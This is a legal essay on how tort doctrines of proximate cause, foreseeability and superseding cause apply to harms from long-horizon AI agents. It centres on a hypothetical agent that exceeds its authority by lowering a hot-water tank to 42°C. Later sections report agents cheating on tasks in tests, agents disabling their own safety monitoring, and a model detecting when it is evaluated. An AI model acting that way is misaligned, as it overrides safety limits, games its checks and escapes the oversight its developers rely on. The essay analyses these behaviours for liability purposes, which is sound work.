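# Proximate cause and liability for harms from long-horizon AI agents

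## What is proximate cause, and what is a long-horizon AI agent?

In tort law, proximate cause limits which of the harms that follow from a wrong the wrongdoer must pay for. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation even if they had no contract with whoever injured them. Newer American texts call this limit "scope of liability", which is probably the better name because the question is seldom about physical nearness and often has little to do with causation.

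A long-horizon AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many actions to pursue a goal, with little human direction between actions. When such an agent harms someone, hundreds of its actions may separate the harm from the last human action. A court then has to decide whether the companies and people at the start of that sequence are liable for the harm.

### Negligence, and why it needs a limit

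The usual claim for an accidental injury is negligence, and the plaintiff (the injured person who sues) has to prove five things. Suppose a café leaves spilled milk on its floor for an hour, and a customer slips and breaks her wrist. The café had a duty to take reasonable care of its customers, and it breached that duty because reasonable staff would have mopped the floor. The breach was a factual cause, or but-for cause, of the injury because she would not have fallen if they had mopped. It was also a proximate cause, because a broken wrist is closely enough connected to the carelessness that the café should pay for it. The last element is damage, so she would have no claim if she had slipped without being hurt. (Some courts combine the two kinds of cause and count four elements.) American courts readily compensate bodily injury and damaged property, but they are much more reluctant when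 a stranger has lost only money, which matters for agents that mostly move money and data.

Because her wrist is in plaster, the customer gives her concert ticket to her brother, and a bus hits him on his way to the concert. His employer loses a contract that he was due to sign that week, and one of the employer's suppliers lays off two people. None of this would have happened but for the milk. The same test also identifies earlier causes, since the customer would not have slipped if an architect had put the counter somewhere else. Factual cause has no built-in limit, so if it were enough for liability, one unmopped floor could bankrupt the café.

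### Three ways to draw the line

The oldest version of the limit is directness. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) traces it to the early English action for trespass, which made a wrongdoer liable for the direct consequences of an act whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. The best-known modern example is the English case *Re Polemis* (1921). Stevedores carelessly let a plank fall into a ship's hold full of petrol vapour, and the plank struck a spark that set off a fire and destroyed the ship. The court made the stevedores' employer pay for the ship because the fire followed directly from the careless act, even though nobody could have expected the spark. On that approach, if the café's customer drops her cup onto a socket as she falls, and the short circuit burns down the flat upstairs, the café pays for the flat. It does not pay for the brother, because a bus driver's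 conduct came in between. But whether a consequence counts as direct depends on how finely one divides up events, and nobody has found a principled way to do that.

Under the foreseeability test, a defendant is liable only for the kind of harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected. English courts adopted the test after the *Wagon Mound* decision rejected *Polemis* in 1961, and most American courts use some form of it. Abungu explains that nobody can take precautions against a risk they cannot know about, so foresight is the first step in finding fault. The café is liable for the wrist injury, but its liability for the burned flat is doubtful. The answer depends largely on whether one describes the harm as "a fire", "damage to the building" or "a short circuit from a dropped cup", and disputes over such descriptions decide many cases.

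The risk rule is the newest of the three. It appears in § 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Restatements do not bind courts, though courts often adopt them. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. The court lists the dangers that made the conduct careless, then checks whether the harm is one of them. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because it might go off. A broken toe is not part of that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it, even though it was foreseeable that a child might drop something heavy on her foot.

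Foreseeability and the risk rule usually lead to the same answer, but the risk rule requires courts and parties to identify exactly what the defendant did wrong before arguing about consequences. Iowa's highest court adopted the risk rule in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), where a couple had left a dismantled trampoline loose in their yard, a storm blew it onto a road, and a driver crashed while avoiding it. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether a crash of that sort was among the risks of leaving a trampoline untied.

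### Palsgraf: a limit on duty or on cause?

American lawyers also disagree about which of the five elements should contain the limit. The classic statement of both positions is *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co.* (1928), a New York case in which Cardozo wrote the decision. Helen Palsgraf was standing on a station platform when two railroad guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a small parcel out of his arms. The parcel was wrapped in newspaper and held fireworks, which exploded on the rails. The shock threw down some scales farther along the platform, and they hit Palsgraf.

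She lost by four votes to three. Cardozo, writing for the majority, reasoned that the guards might have wronged the parcel's owner, but that nothing about a bundle wrapped in newspaper warned them of danger to a woman standing well away from it. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed", he wrote. The guards had therefore not been negligent toward her, and causation, remote or proximate, was not at issue. Under his test, a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen, as long as the possibility of an accident was clear.

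Judge Andrews, dissenting, argued that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. Once an act unreasonably endangers somebody, the actor is liable to everyone it in fact hurts, up to the limit of proximate cause. He wrote that courts stop tracing consequences at some point "because of convenience, of public policy, of a rough sense of justice", and he called this practical politics rather than logic. His example was New York's rule on fires. If a railroad's sparks ignite a farmer's haystack and the fire burns down both the farmer's house and the neighbor's, the railroad pays the farmer but not the neighbor, although it harmed both just as directly.

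Instead of a rule, he offered a list of things to consider: whether the sequence was natural and continuous, whether the act was a substantial factor in the result, whether there were too many intervening causes, whether a prudent person could have foreseen the result, and how remote it was in time and space. He thought distance counted because the farther away the result, the more surely other causes have contributed to it. Long-horizon agents can make distance a less reliable guide to those other causes. An agent can take nine hundred actions in one afternoon on one server, so a result may be near in time and still come after many intervening events.

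Whether courts treat foreseeability as a question of duty or proximate cause affects who decides it. Judges normally decide duty and can end a case on it before trial, while proximate cause normally goes to the jury. A company that wins on foreseeability at the duty stage therefore never faces a jury. The Third Restatement sides with Andrews and treats foreseeability as a matter for breach and scope of liability, but some states still rely on it heavily when deciding duty. Abungu considers those states the most urgent problem for people injured by AI agents, and proposes that courts there treat physical injury from an agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse as categorically foreseeable. Proximate cause would remain a question of fact in each case, so its tests would still matter if courts adopted the proposal.

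### Intervening and superseding causes

An intervening cause is an act or event that comes after the defendant's conduct and helps to produce the harm. In *Thompson* it was the storm, and in the example of the concert-going brother it was the bus. Nearly every accident has an intervening cause, and it does not by itself relieve the defendant of liability. A café that leaves milk on the floor is still liable if someone slips on it after being jostled by another customer.

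A superseding cause is an intervening cause that relieves the earlier party of liability. The term states a court's conclusion that the earlier party should not be liable. The court reaches that conclusion with the same tests it uses for proximate cause generally. Where foreseeability governs, a later act supersedes if it was so extraordinary that the defendant had no reason to expect it. Under the risk rule, the judge or jury considers whether the later act was one of the dangers that made the defendant careless. For example, someone who leaves a car running outside a school can hardly argue that a teenager driving it away was a superseding cause.

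### Product liability

Someone hurt by an AI agent may also sue under product liability. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists the three kinds of defect that American law covers: manufacturing defects, where a particular unit was made incorrectly; design defects, where every unit is flawed; and warning defects, where the instructions left out a danger. The injured person can sue any firm in the supply chain. Liability is usually strict, meaning that the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Design defect claims are often an exception in practice, because many courts ask whether the maker could have adopted a safer alternative, which is close to asking whether the maker took care. Failure to warn tends to work in the same way.

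Proximate cause limits liability even where liability does not depend on whether the defendant was careful. If a kettle with a faulty thermostat scalds its owner, the manufacturer must pay, however careful its factory was. Suppose instead that the owner notices the fault in time, boxes up the kettle to return it, and trips over the box in the hall. The owner would not have fallen without the defect, but no court would make the manufacturer pay for the fall, because the defect was not its proximate cause.

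Whether an AI agent is a product is unsettled. Gabison and Xian note that software has features of both a product and a service, and they think agents become more like services, where negligence is the usual rule, as they become more autonomous. Courts, however, seem to be growing more open to product claims. One sign Abungu cites is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida let product claims over a chatbot go forward. He still concentrates on negligence, partly because foreseeability has a different role in product cases. The role does differ, but only in degree, because the leading modern test of design defect counts only the foreseeable risks of a design.

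### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or change a thermostat by itself. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in ordinary software called a scaffold. In the tests behind *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, the scaffold gives the model its tools and manages a loop.

The agent works in a loop. The scaffold gives the model the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model writes the next action, such as a command to open a file or fill in a web form. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on time or text. The record serves as short-term memory. Because a model can read only so much text at once, on longer jobs the agent also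 needs to save notes and look them up later, and a mistake in the notes at step 40 may still affect the work at step 400.

To describe how much of this a person controls, Abungu uses a scale by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that runs from 0 to 4. At level 2, the system picks its own tools but a human fixes the order of work. At level 3, where long-horizon agents begin, the human sets only the objective, and the agent works out how and when to do each part. At level 4, the agent also writes and runs new code without prompting. Abungu puts products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at level 3 and knew of no public level 4 system when his article came out in April 2026, though coding agents already make the boundary between the two levels unclear because they write and run programs.

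### How long a task can agents finish?

The standard measure is METR's time horizon. METR takes tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures or estimates how long each takes a human expert. It runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon does not necessarily run for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

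The latest figure comes from METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new set of tasks are estimates. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design tests that its staff could use, the staff found none of the designs good enough.

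Agents do worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real one and 41 times longer than Google's. According to Faisal's account of the same analysis, the real horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. These ratios depend on the extrapolation, and an 80% standard always gives a shorter horizon than a 50% one, so they don't refute the working-week figure. They are consistent with the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for an employee.

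For liability, an agent's failures matter at least as much as its successes. Users can give an agent a job well beyond its horizon, and an agent that will eventually fail still takes real actions along the way. Some failures are also repeatable. METR found that on tasks near a GPT-5 agent's horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A developer or deployer who tests an agent can therefore find some failures in advance, and will have trouble calling those unforeseeable.

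### From the developer to the injured person

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model and builds an agent on it. A property-software company, the deployer, configures the agent to run apartment buildings and connects it to their boilers. A landlord, the user, tells it to cut the winter energy bill by a fifth. Over six weeks the agent takes 900 actions. It compares tariffs, rewrites heating schedules, emails a contractor, and lowers the hot-water tank from 60°C to 42°C, a temperature at which Legionella bacteria can multiply. A tenant catches Legionnaires' disease. The tenant cannot sue the agent, which is not a legal person and has no money, so the claim has to be against the landlord, the deployer or the developer.

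The case could go either way on directness, because no outsider interfered but there were a great many steps. Foreseeability depends on whose foresight counts, since any heating engineer knows this danger but a model developer may never have thought about water tanks. Under the risk rule, the result depends on which wrong the tenant can prove. The illness is squarely within the risk if the developer was careless in releasing an agent that it knew would change safety settings without asking, but not if the tenant can prove only that the developer stored customers' passwords badly.

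The number of steps makes any test that relies on likelihood harder to apply. Suppose each action independently has one chance in a thousand of doing damage. Over 900 actions, the chance of at least one damaging action is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%. Some mishap was therefore more likely than not, even though the particular one that occurred was unlikely. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasize the odd sequence of events.

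The agent also has discretion at each step. Nobody chose 42°C. The landlord asked for savings, the deployer supplied the controls, and the developer supplied a model that could have done the job in many other ways. Gabison and Xian point out that a model's behavior can differ from one trial to the next even on an identical prompt. The same instruction might therefore have done no harm in the building next door. The law of intervening causes developed around human beings and forces of nature, and American courts have no settled rule on whether an agent's choice resembles either.

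The last difficulty is that knowledge is divided among several firms. Companies that sell agents largely get their models from someone else, according to Gabison and Xian, so even "the developer" may be two companies, one that trained the model and one that built the agent around it. The developer knows how the model tends to fail, the deployer knows that it has connected the model to boilers, and the landlord knows that the building is full of elderly tenants. Anyone who knew all three facts could easily foresee the illness, but each defendant can say, perhaps truthfully, that it knew only some of them.

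## How precisely must the harm be foreseeable?

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how one describes it. One example is the tenant who caught Legionnaires' disease after an agent turned down a hot-water tank. Described broadly, an agent exceeded its authority and somebody fell ill, which anyone who sells agents could have expected. A narrower description, also accurate, is that an agent with orders to save energy compared tariffs, rewrote heating schedules, emailed a contractor and then set one particular tank to 42°C, which nobody could have predicted. Long-horizon agents make the problem worse because every action in the log is another detail a defendant can add to the narrow description.

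### Choosing a description

Clarence Morris, a mid-twentieth-century torts scholar, thought any jury would call the most ordinary accidents foreseeable and the most freakish ones unforeseeable. *Foreseeability Conventions*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, recounts his view that an accident between these extremes is unforeseeable if described in detail and foreseeable if described generally, and that the law offers no authoritative guide to choosing between the descriptions.

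The article's main example is *Kinsman Transit* (1964). A badly moored cargo ship broke loose on the Buffalo River, knocked a second ship free, and drifted with it into a drawbridge whose operator had left early for a tavern. The ships and the wreckage dammed the river, which flooded factories for three miles upstream. Nobody would have predicted that whole sequence, but Judge Henry Friendly considered only whether riverside property owners were foreseeable victims of a badly moored ship, and the owners won. The risk rule has the same difficulty because its result depends on how the risk is described. The flood falls within the risk of a loose ship if that risk is "damage to property", but not if it is "collision".

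A dissenting judge used the narrow description in *Derdiarian v Felix Contracting Corp*, a New York case. A driver had a seizure and his car ran into a street excavation, where it hit a worker and splashed him with hot liquid from a kettle. The jury held the contractor liable for failing to fence off the site properly. The dissenting judge broke the accident into numbered events, starting with the worker not working at that moment, and wrote that one might as well expect a helicopter to land on the kettle. New York's highest court upheld the verdict anyway in 1980. A developer's lawyer could make the same argument by breaking an agent's log into several thousand numbered events.

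*Foreseeability Conventions* attributes the test's survival to judges' settled habits about how much detail to use in describing the harm, which differ between fields of law. In contract cases, judges describe the loss specifically because the parties could have discussed it when they made the deal. They are also specific in criminal cases, because punishment is severe. In tort, they describe the harm fairly generally. A deployer that sues a developer for breach of contract may therefore face a harder test than an injured stranger who sues the same developer in tort over the same incident.

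### The kind of harm and the manner

The habit in tort comes largely from three cases about fire and heat. The earliest is the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. The Privy Council, a court in London, heard final appeals from Australia at the time. Furnace oil spilled from the ship and spread across the water to a wharf. According to the Casebriefs summary, molten metal from the wharf owner's workmen then set fire to floating cotton waste, which ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

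The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The wharf's owner had itself argued that the spill must have been petrol, only because it had burned. The oil had also congealed on the slipways, a foreseeable but slight harm for which the owner claimed nothing. The Australian courts followed *Polemis* and held the defendant liable for the fire because it was a direct result of the spill.

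The Privy Council reversed the lower courts. It thought it unjust to hold someone liable for every grave consequence of a minor lapse merely because some trivial damage was foreseeable. Liability depended on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred. The fouling of the slipways was foreseeable but the fire was not, so liability for the fouling could not extend to the fire.

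In a less famous passage of the judgment that matters more for agents, the Privy Council thought it would be wrong for a defendant to escape liability for indirect damage if he could reasonably have foreseen the intervening events that led to it. A developer therefore cannot escape liability merely because many steps separate release from injury.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords decided how closely an accident must match what was foreseeable. In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy exploring with his ten-year-old uncle knocked one of the lamps into the hole. Paraffin vapor exploded, and the boy was badly burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected a lamp to explode like that, so the Scottish courts rejected his claim.

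The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed his appeal. The child had burned himself, which was an obvious risk of playing with a paraffin lamp. Lord Guest called the explosion only one way in which burning can happen. Lord Reid said it was no defense that a known source of danger had "behaved in an unpredictable way". It also didn't matter that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected. Lord Pearce thought it would be unfair to demand "too great precision" from injured people, because accidents can happen in innumerable ways.

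Nine months later, Lord Pearce also wrote the leading judgment in the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), but this time the injured man lost. Someone at a factory knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the bath erupted and burned Doughty, who had come in with a message for the foreman. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over twenty years. Only experiments after the accident showed that the material gives off water at such temperatures, creating steam that throws out the liquid.

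Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*, arguing that a falling cover could foreseeably splash and burn someone, and that an eruption was just a bigger splash. The judges disagreed. Lord Pearce attributed the accident to "the intrusion of a new and unexpected factor", a phrase Lord Reid had used in *Hughes* for cases where the defendant would not be liable. Lord Justice Diplock distinguished the risk of a splash, which everybody knew about, from the risk of an explosion, which nobody knew about. The splash would have reached only about a foot, and it had hurt no one. The factory had not been careless about the explosion, since on what anyone then knew, even dropping the cover in deliberately would not have seemed to risk one.

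The two decisions are hard to reconcile by the kind of injury alone, since both victims were burned by something everyone knew to be hot. The better distinction is that the Post Office had to guard the lamp because of the very danger that hurt the boy, whereas no precaution the factory owed Doughty was meant to prevent an eruption. Even so, the court could have described the danger in *Doughty* as "burns from the contents of the bath", and he would then probably have won. Merrills, a law lecturer writing a little over ten years after *The Wagon Mound*, observed that some later judgments seemed to bring back refinements the decision was supposed to have removed.

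Harms from agents will usually resemble *Hughes*. Suppose a developer knows that its agent sometimes changes safety settings to meet a target. If the agent does this by an absurdly roundabout route, such as emailing a contractor who then turns down the tank, the route should not excuse the developer. A *Doughty* defense works only if nobody in the field suspected the hazard, so it is lost once the hazard becomes known. After the experiments, any factory that let one of those covers fall into its bath would have had no excuse.

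### The American rule on strange accidents

Section 435 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the predecessor of the Restatement that contains the risk rule, also addresses this question. Under subsection (1), a defendant whose carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm can be liable even if neither the extent of the harm nor the manner in which it occurred was foreseeable. As an exception, subsection (2) lets a court find that the conduct was not a legal cause if, in hindsight, it seems "highly extraordinary" that the conduct should have brought about the harm.

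In *Brown v. Tinneny* (1980), two boys in Pennsylvania were throwing things at each other on the way home from school. One picked up a small vial from the roadside. The cap came off in a scuffle, and nitric acid burned a thirteen-year-old girl ten to fifteen feet away. The jury found for the boys, but Judge Spaeth, writing for the appeal court, ordered a new trial because the trial judge had let the jury apply § 435(2), which is for the court to apply. Spaeth thought it somewhat unusual, but not highly extraordinary, for an unmarked vial by a road to hold something corrosive. The opinion also quotes an official comment to § 435 that is very nearly the risk rule, since it treats an extraordinary result as a sign that the hazard was not one of those that made the conduct negligent.

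Under Section 435(2), courts judge the harm in hindsight, while the Privy Council required foresight. With agents, hindsight may help the injured person, because a complete log shows how each action led to the next. A result that nobody would have predicted can look ordinary to someone who traces it back through the log.

### Unpredictability that the developer chose

Several scholars doubt that negligence law can be applied to AI at all. They argue that if even a system's developers cannot explain or predict its behavior, no reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. Abungu replies that developers chose to build such systems, and that this choice should count against them.

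His argument rests on what he calls abstraction choices, an idea he takes from Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar. Engineers define a component by its inputs, outputs and the relation between them, and ignore everything else. The designer of a coffee machine thinks about water, beans and coffee, but not about where the beans come from. Designers usually choose this boundary for reasons of cost or efficiency, and the choice implies a claim about what they are responsible for.

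Abungu applies this to opacity and to autonomy. Developers use large neural networks because they are more accurate than decision trees or rule-based systems, but they give up the ability to explain the result. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and let the model learn how to earn it, so they cannot specify how it will handle every situation. Because developers benefit from both choices, Abungu thinks it would be unjust to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defense. He points out that American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct deprived the plaintiff of evidence.

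He considers three replies. The first is that unpredictability is intrinsic to such systems. He accepts part of this, but answers that developers could draw their boundaries more thoughtfully and that ignoring known risks is still a choice. The second is that companies spend heavily on making models interpretable, which he regards as a late fix for systems built for performance. The third is that everybody in the industry builds models this way, and he answers that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

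The argument is more convincing for autonomy than for opacity. A developer can decide whether an agent may change a boiler setting without asking someone. But nobody knows how to build a capable general agent out of decision trees, so a developer who wants to avoid opacity can only decline to build the product. Abungu comes close to conceding this when he writes that the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. If the argument extends to the decision to build the product at all, it supports strict liability, which makes developers pay for whatever harm their agents cause, rather than a looser test of foreseeability.

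It does weaken the *Doughty* defense, however. The factory had used its covers safely for twenty years. A developer that releases an opaque agent is more like a factory that knows its bath sometimes erupts but has never found out why.

### Where to relax the test

Abungu would change only the duty stage. He sorts the states into three groups. Courts in states such as Oregon effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable, and he would not change their approach. Courts in states such as Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it, which he would allow only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. Courts in states such as New York examine the facts of each case before they recognize a duty, and he would replace that inquiry with a rule that personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction is always foreseeable.

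He illustrates the difference with an agent that schedules surgeries for a hospital. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In the New York group, the developer could argue that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and win before trial. Under Abungu's rule, the case would continue to breach and proximate cause.

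At those later stages, Abungu would keep the existing, fact-specific test. Unless the developer has a chance to show that the particular injury was not foreseeable, the rule would amount to unlimited liability. Juries have dealt with difficult science before, and they can weigh evidence that a categorical rule would ignore, such as whether the hospital used the model properly or retrained it so heavily that its developer should no longer be liable. He thinks the law at this stage does not systematically disadvantage plaintiffs.

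That last claim may not hold for agents. Abungu lists "an unexpected chain of events" among the grounds on which a plaintiff can lose at proximate cause, and an agent that takes thousands of actions produces such chains all the time. But courts found the harm foreseeable in two of his examples. In one, a collision sent a railroad engine out of control around a circular track until it struck a passenger. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone that later fell and killed someone. If juries interpret foreseeability as broadly in agent cases, and judges instruct them in the terms of § 435(1), plaintiffs should be able to establish proximate cause.

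According to Abungu, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to read foreseeability broadly when deciding proximate cause. They would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm. This would matter most in states that have already taken foreseeability out of duty, where Abungu's own proposal changes least. In the Legionnaires' case, a jury following Weil's approach could treat the harm as foreseeable if it found that the developer should have expected its agent to override safety settings. Under the approach Abungu wants to keep, the developer could still argue that bacteria in a water tank are a different kind of harm from anything it had reason to expect. Even under a broad test, the plaintiff would still have to prove carelessness, a requirement that Weil, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important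 Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, counts as one of the two main failings of current law.

### Dividing fault

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that general foreseeability helps establish a duty, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties. The objection is correct but limited. If the foreseeable event is "an agent exceeds its authority", the developer, the deployer and the landlord could all foresee it, so that description gives no basis for dividing fault among them. Yao proposes looking instead at how the person and the agent worked together.

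However, a court applies proximate cause to each defendant separately to decide whether that defendant is liable at all, and more than one can be. It divides responsibility among them later, under comparative fault, and can then consider details that it left out of the general description of the harm. The landlord knew that the tenants were elderly, and the deployer knew that it had connected the agent to boilers and could have blocked any setting below 60°C. Someone who could foresee the harm more specifically usually had an easier and more specific way to prevent it, and so deserves a larger share of the blame. A court can therefore sensibly describe the harm broadly when deciding who is liable and narrowly when deciding each defendant's share.

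### Many small risks

Foreseeability also depends on how likely the harm is, because people need not guard against every risk they can imagine. In *Cunis v. Brennan* (1974), as quoted in CALI's casebook chapter *Negligence*, the Illinois court excluded risks so unlikely that they "would commonly be disregarded". A small risk can still count if it is easy to avoid. When other victims of the same fire sued in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), the Privy Council had different evidence and found that the ship's engineer should have recognized a slight risk of fire. It held the defendant liable because stopping the spill would have cost the defendant nothing.

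The 59% risk worked out earlier for a job of 900 actions comes from a general formula. Let *p* be the chance of a serious error in each action, so the chance of avoiding one is 1 − *p*. If the actions are independent, the chance of avoiding a serious error in all *n* actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one serious error in 5,000 actions is about 39%.

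The formula gives the chance of some serious error, and courts want to know about a kind of harm. Suppose that serious errors come in a hundred equally likely kinds, and that only one of them, say unsafe water temperatures, is the subject of the lawsuit. The level-of-generality problem then shows up in the numbers:

| Actions in the job | Any serious error (1 in 10,000 per action) | One particular kind (1 in 1,000,000 per action) |
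|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 4.9% |

A landlord who runs one job of 5,000 actions might reasonably disregard a 0.5% risk of a particular kind of error. A developer whose customers run a thousand such jobs should expect about five errors of that kind, and about 390 jobs with a serious error of some kind. An error that is unlikely in one user's job can therefore be almost certain to happen in at least one of the thousand. To keep the chance of any serious error in a 5,000-action job below 1%, the developer would need a serious error rate of about one in 500,000 actions.

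All of this assumes that errors are independent, but a real agent's errors aren't. An agent that misreads its goal at the start may make the same mistake all day. Suppose that one job in a hundred goes wrong in this way, that 1% of the actions in that job are serious errors, and that the other jobs contain none. The average is still 1 error in 10,000 actions, but the chance that a given job contains any serious error falls from 39% to about 1%, and the bad job contains around fifty. METR's finding that an agent always failed some tasks and always completed others suggests that failures cluster somewhat like this.

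The formula also ignores changes in *p* from one action to the next. Reading a file is much less dangerous than deleting one, an agent may notice a mistake and repair it, and a mistake in its notes can make later actions riskier. *p* is also hard to estimate. Even if actions were independent, a developer would need about 30,000 in a row without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, and many more if errors were clustered. The formula is good evidence that small risks accumulate, but a plaintiff who presents the 39% figure to a jury should expect a defense expert to challenge it.

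### What published tests make foreseeable

Developers and outside testers now publish a good deal about how agents misbehave. In tests that the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026, agents cheated on their tasks in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

A company that deploys a model at the top of that range could hardly claim in court that it didn't expect cheating. Even a rate of 0.8% is one run in 125, so a business with thousands of runs a week would see cheating many times a week if its own tasks resembled the tests. Under the reasoning in *Hughes*, it would not matter that the agent cheated in a novel way, as long as cheating on that sort of task could foreseeably cause that sort of injury.

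However, the figures are weaker evidence than a plaintiff might like. An agent that fakes a test result in a spreadsheet may never endanger anybody, so the plaintiff still has to connect the cheating to a kind of harm. The rates are per run, so one cannot use them in the formula as per-action rates. They also describe scenarios that the testers chose rather than the work of a particular landlord or hospital. Courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, so results from December 2026 cannot show what a deployer should have foreseen in June, although the developer may already have had similar results of its own in June.

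Disclosures of real incidents are often better evidence because they identify a specific kind of misconduct. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (*Fortune*, October 2026) counts 19 published cases of OpenAI's agents misbehaving. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI could not now call that behavior a new and unexpected factor, and other developers would have trouble doing so, but an ordinary customer who had never heard of the incidents probably still could.

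Low rates in testing also call for some caution, because a model that behaves better when tested will produce figures that understate the risk in use. Developers report a model's test results and known risks in a system card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. A developer that has reported this about its own model cannot rely on the figures as if it were unaware that they might understate the risk.

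Foreseeability covers what a defendant should have known as well as what it knew, so it depends partly on how much testing a court expects. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot predict harmful AI behavior by instinct, so foreseeability depends largely on how diligently the system's creators have looked for it. Rane would have courts presume that AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior, but let developers rebut this with published analyses of the model and independent tests on a representative range of actual uses. For a long-horizon agent, representative tests would have to include jobs of realistic length, because fifty harmless actions are very weak evidence that five thousand would be harmless.

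## Can the agent's own decision break the chain?

Suppose the tenant with Legionnaires' disease proves that the developer should have expected its agent to override safety settings. The developer might reply that the agent, not anyone at the company, decided to turn down the hot-water tank, and that this decision was a superseding cause that relieves the developer of liability. This argument is weak in both American and English law, mainly because the agent is not a person whom the tenant could sue instead. The claim can still fail if nobody could have foreseen that kind of decision, but it then fails for lack of foreseeability, and the agent's autonomy is only part of the evidence for that.

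### A firework in a market

*Scott v Shepherd*, an English case from 1773, is the classic case on harm that follows from several people's actions in turn. Shepherd threw a lit squib, a small gunpowder firework, into a crowded covered market, where it landed on a gingerbread stall. A man named Willis picked it up and threw it across the market to protect himself and the gingerbread. It landed on the stall of Ryal, another gingerbread seller, who threw it again. It hit Scott in the face, exploded and put out one of his eyes.

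Scott sued Shepherd in trespass, a form of action that covered only direct injuries, so the judges had to decide whether an injury after three throws was direct. Most thought it was. Chief Justice De Grey treated everything up to the explosion as a continuation of Shepherd's throw. He rejected the argument that free agents had intervened, because Willis and Ryal had acted under "a compulsive necessity" to protect themselves. Justice Blackstone dissented. He thought both men had used their own judgment, unlike a wild beast or a madman, which are mere instruments of whoever turns them loose. He also thought that they could have got rid of the squib more carefully, and that Scott could have sued Ryal.

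De Grey's reasoning would still have applied after forty throws. By the same reasoning, an agent's 900 actions do not break a chain merely by their number. The judges disagreed about whether the men in the middle had acted freely, and that question is harder to answer for an agent. The boiler agent was not reacting to a threat, and it could have cut the bill in many other ways, so in De Grey's sense it had more freedom than Willis did.

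But a free person can also be at fault, which is why Blackstone thought Scott had a claim against Ryal. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), likewise gave special weight to the voluntary act of a human being who knows what he is doing. An agent may produce reasoning much like a human's, but the tenant still cannot sue it, so for this purpose it is like Blackstone's wild beast.

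### The six factors of § 442

Section 442 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six considerations for deciding whether an intervening force is a superseding cause. The table applies them to a developer that carelessly released the boiler agent.

| Factor | The agent's choice of 42°C |
|---|---|
| Did the force bring about a different kind of harm from the one the negligence would otherwise have caused? | Little help to the developer. The agent harms nobody until it acts, so there is no "otherwise" to compare. |
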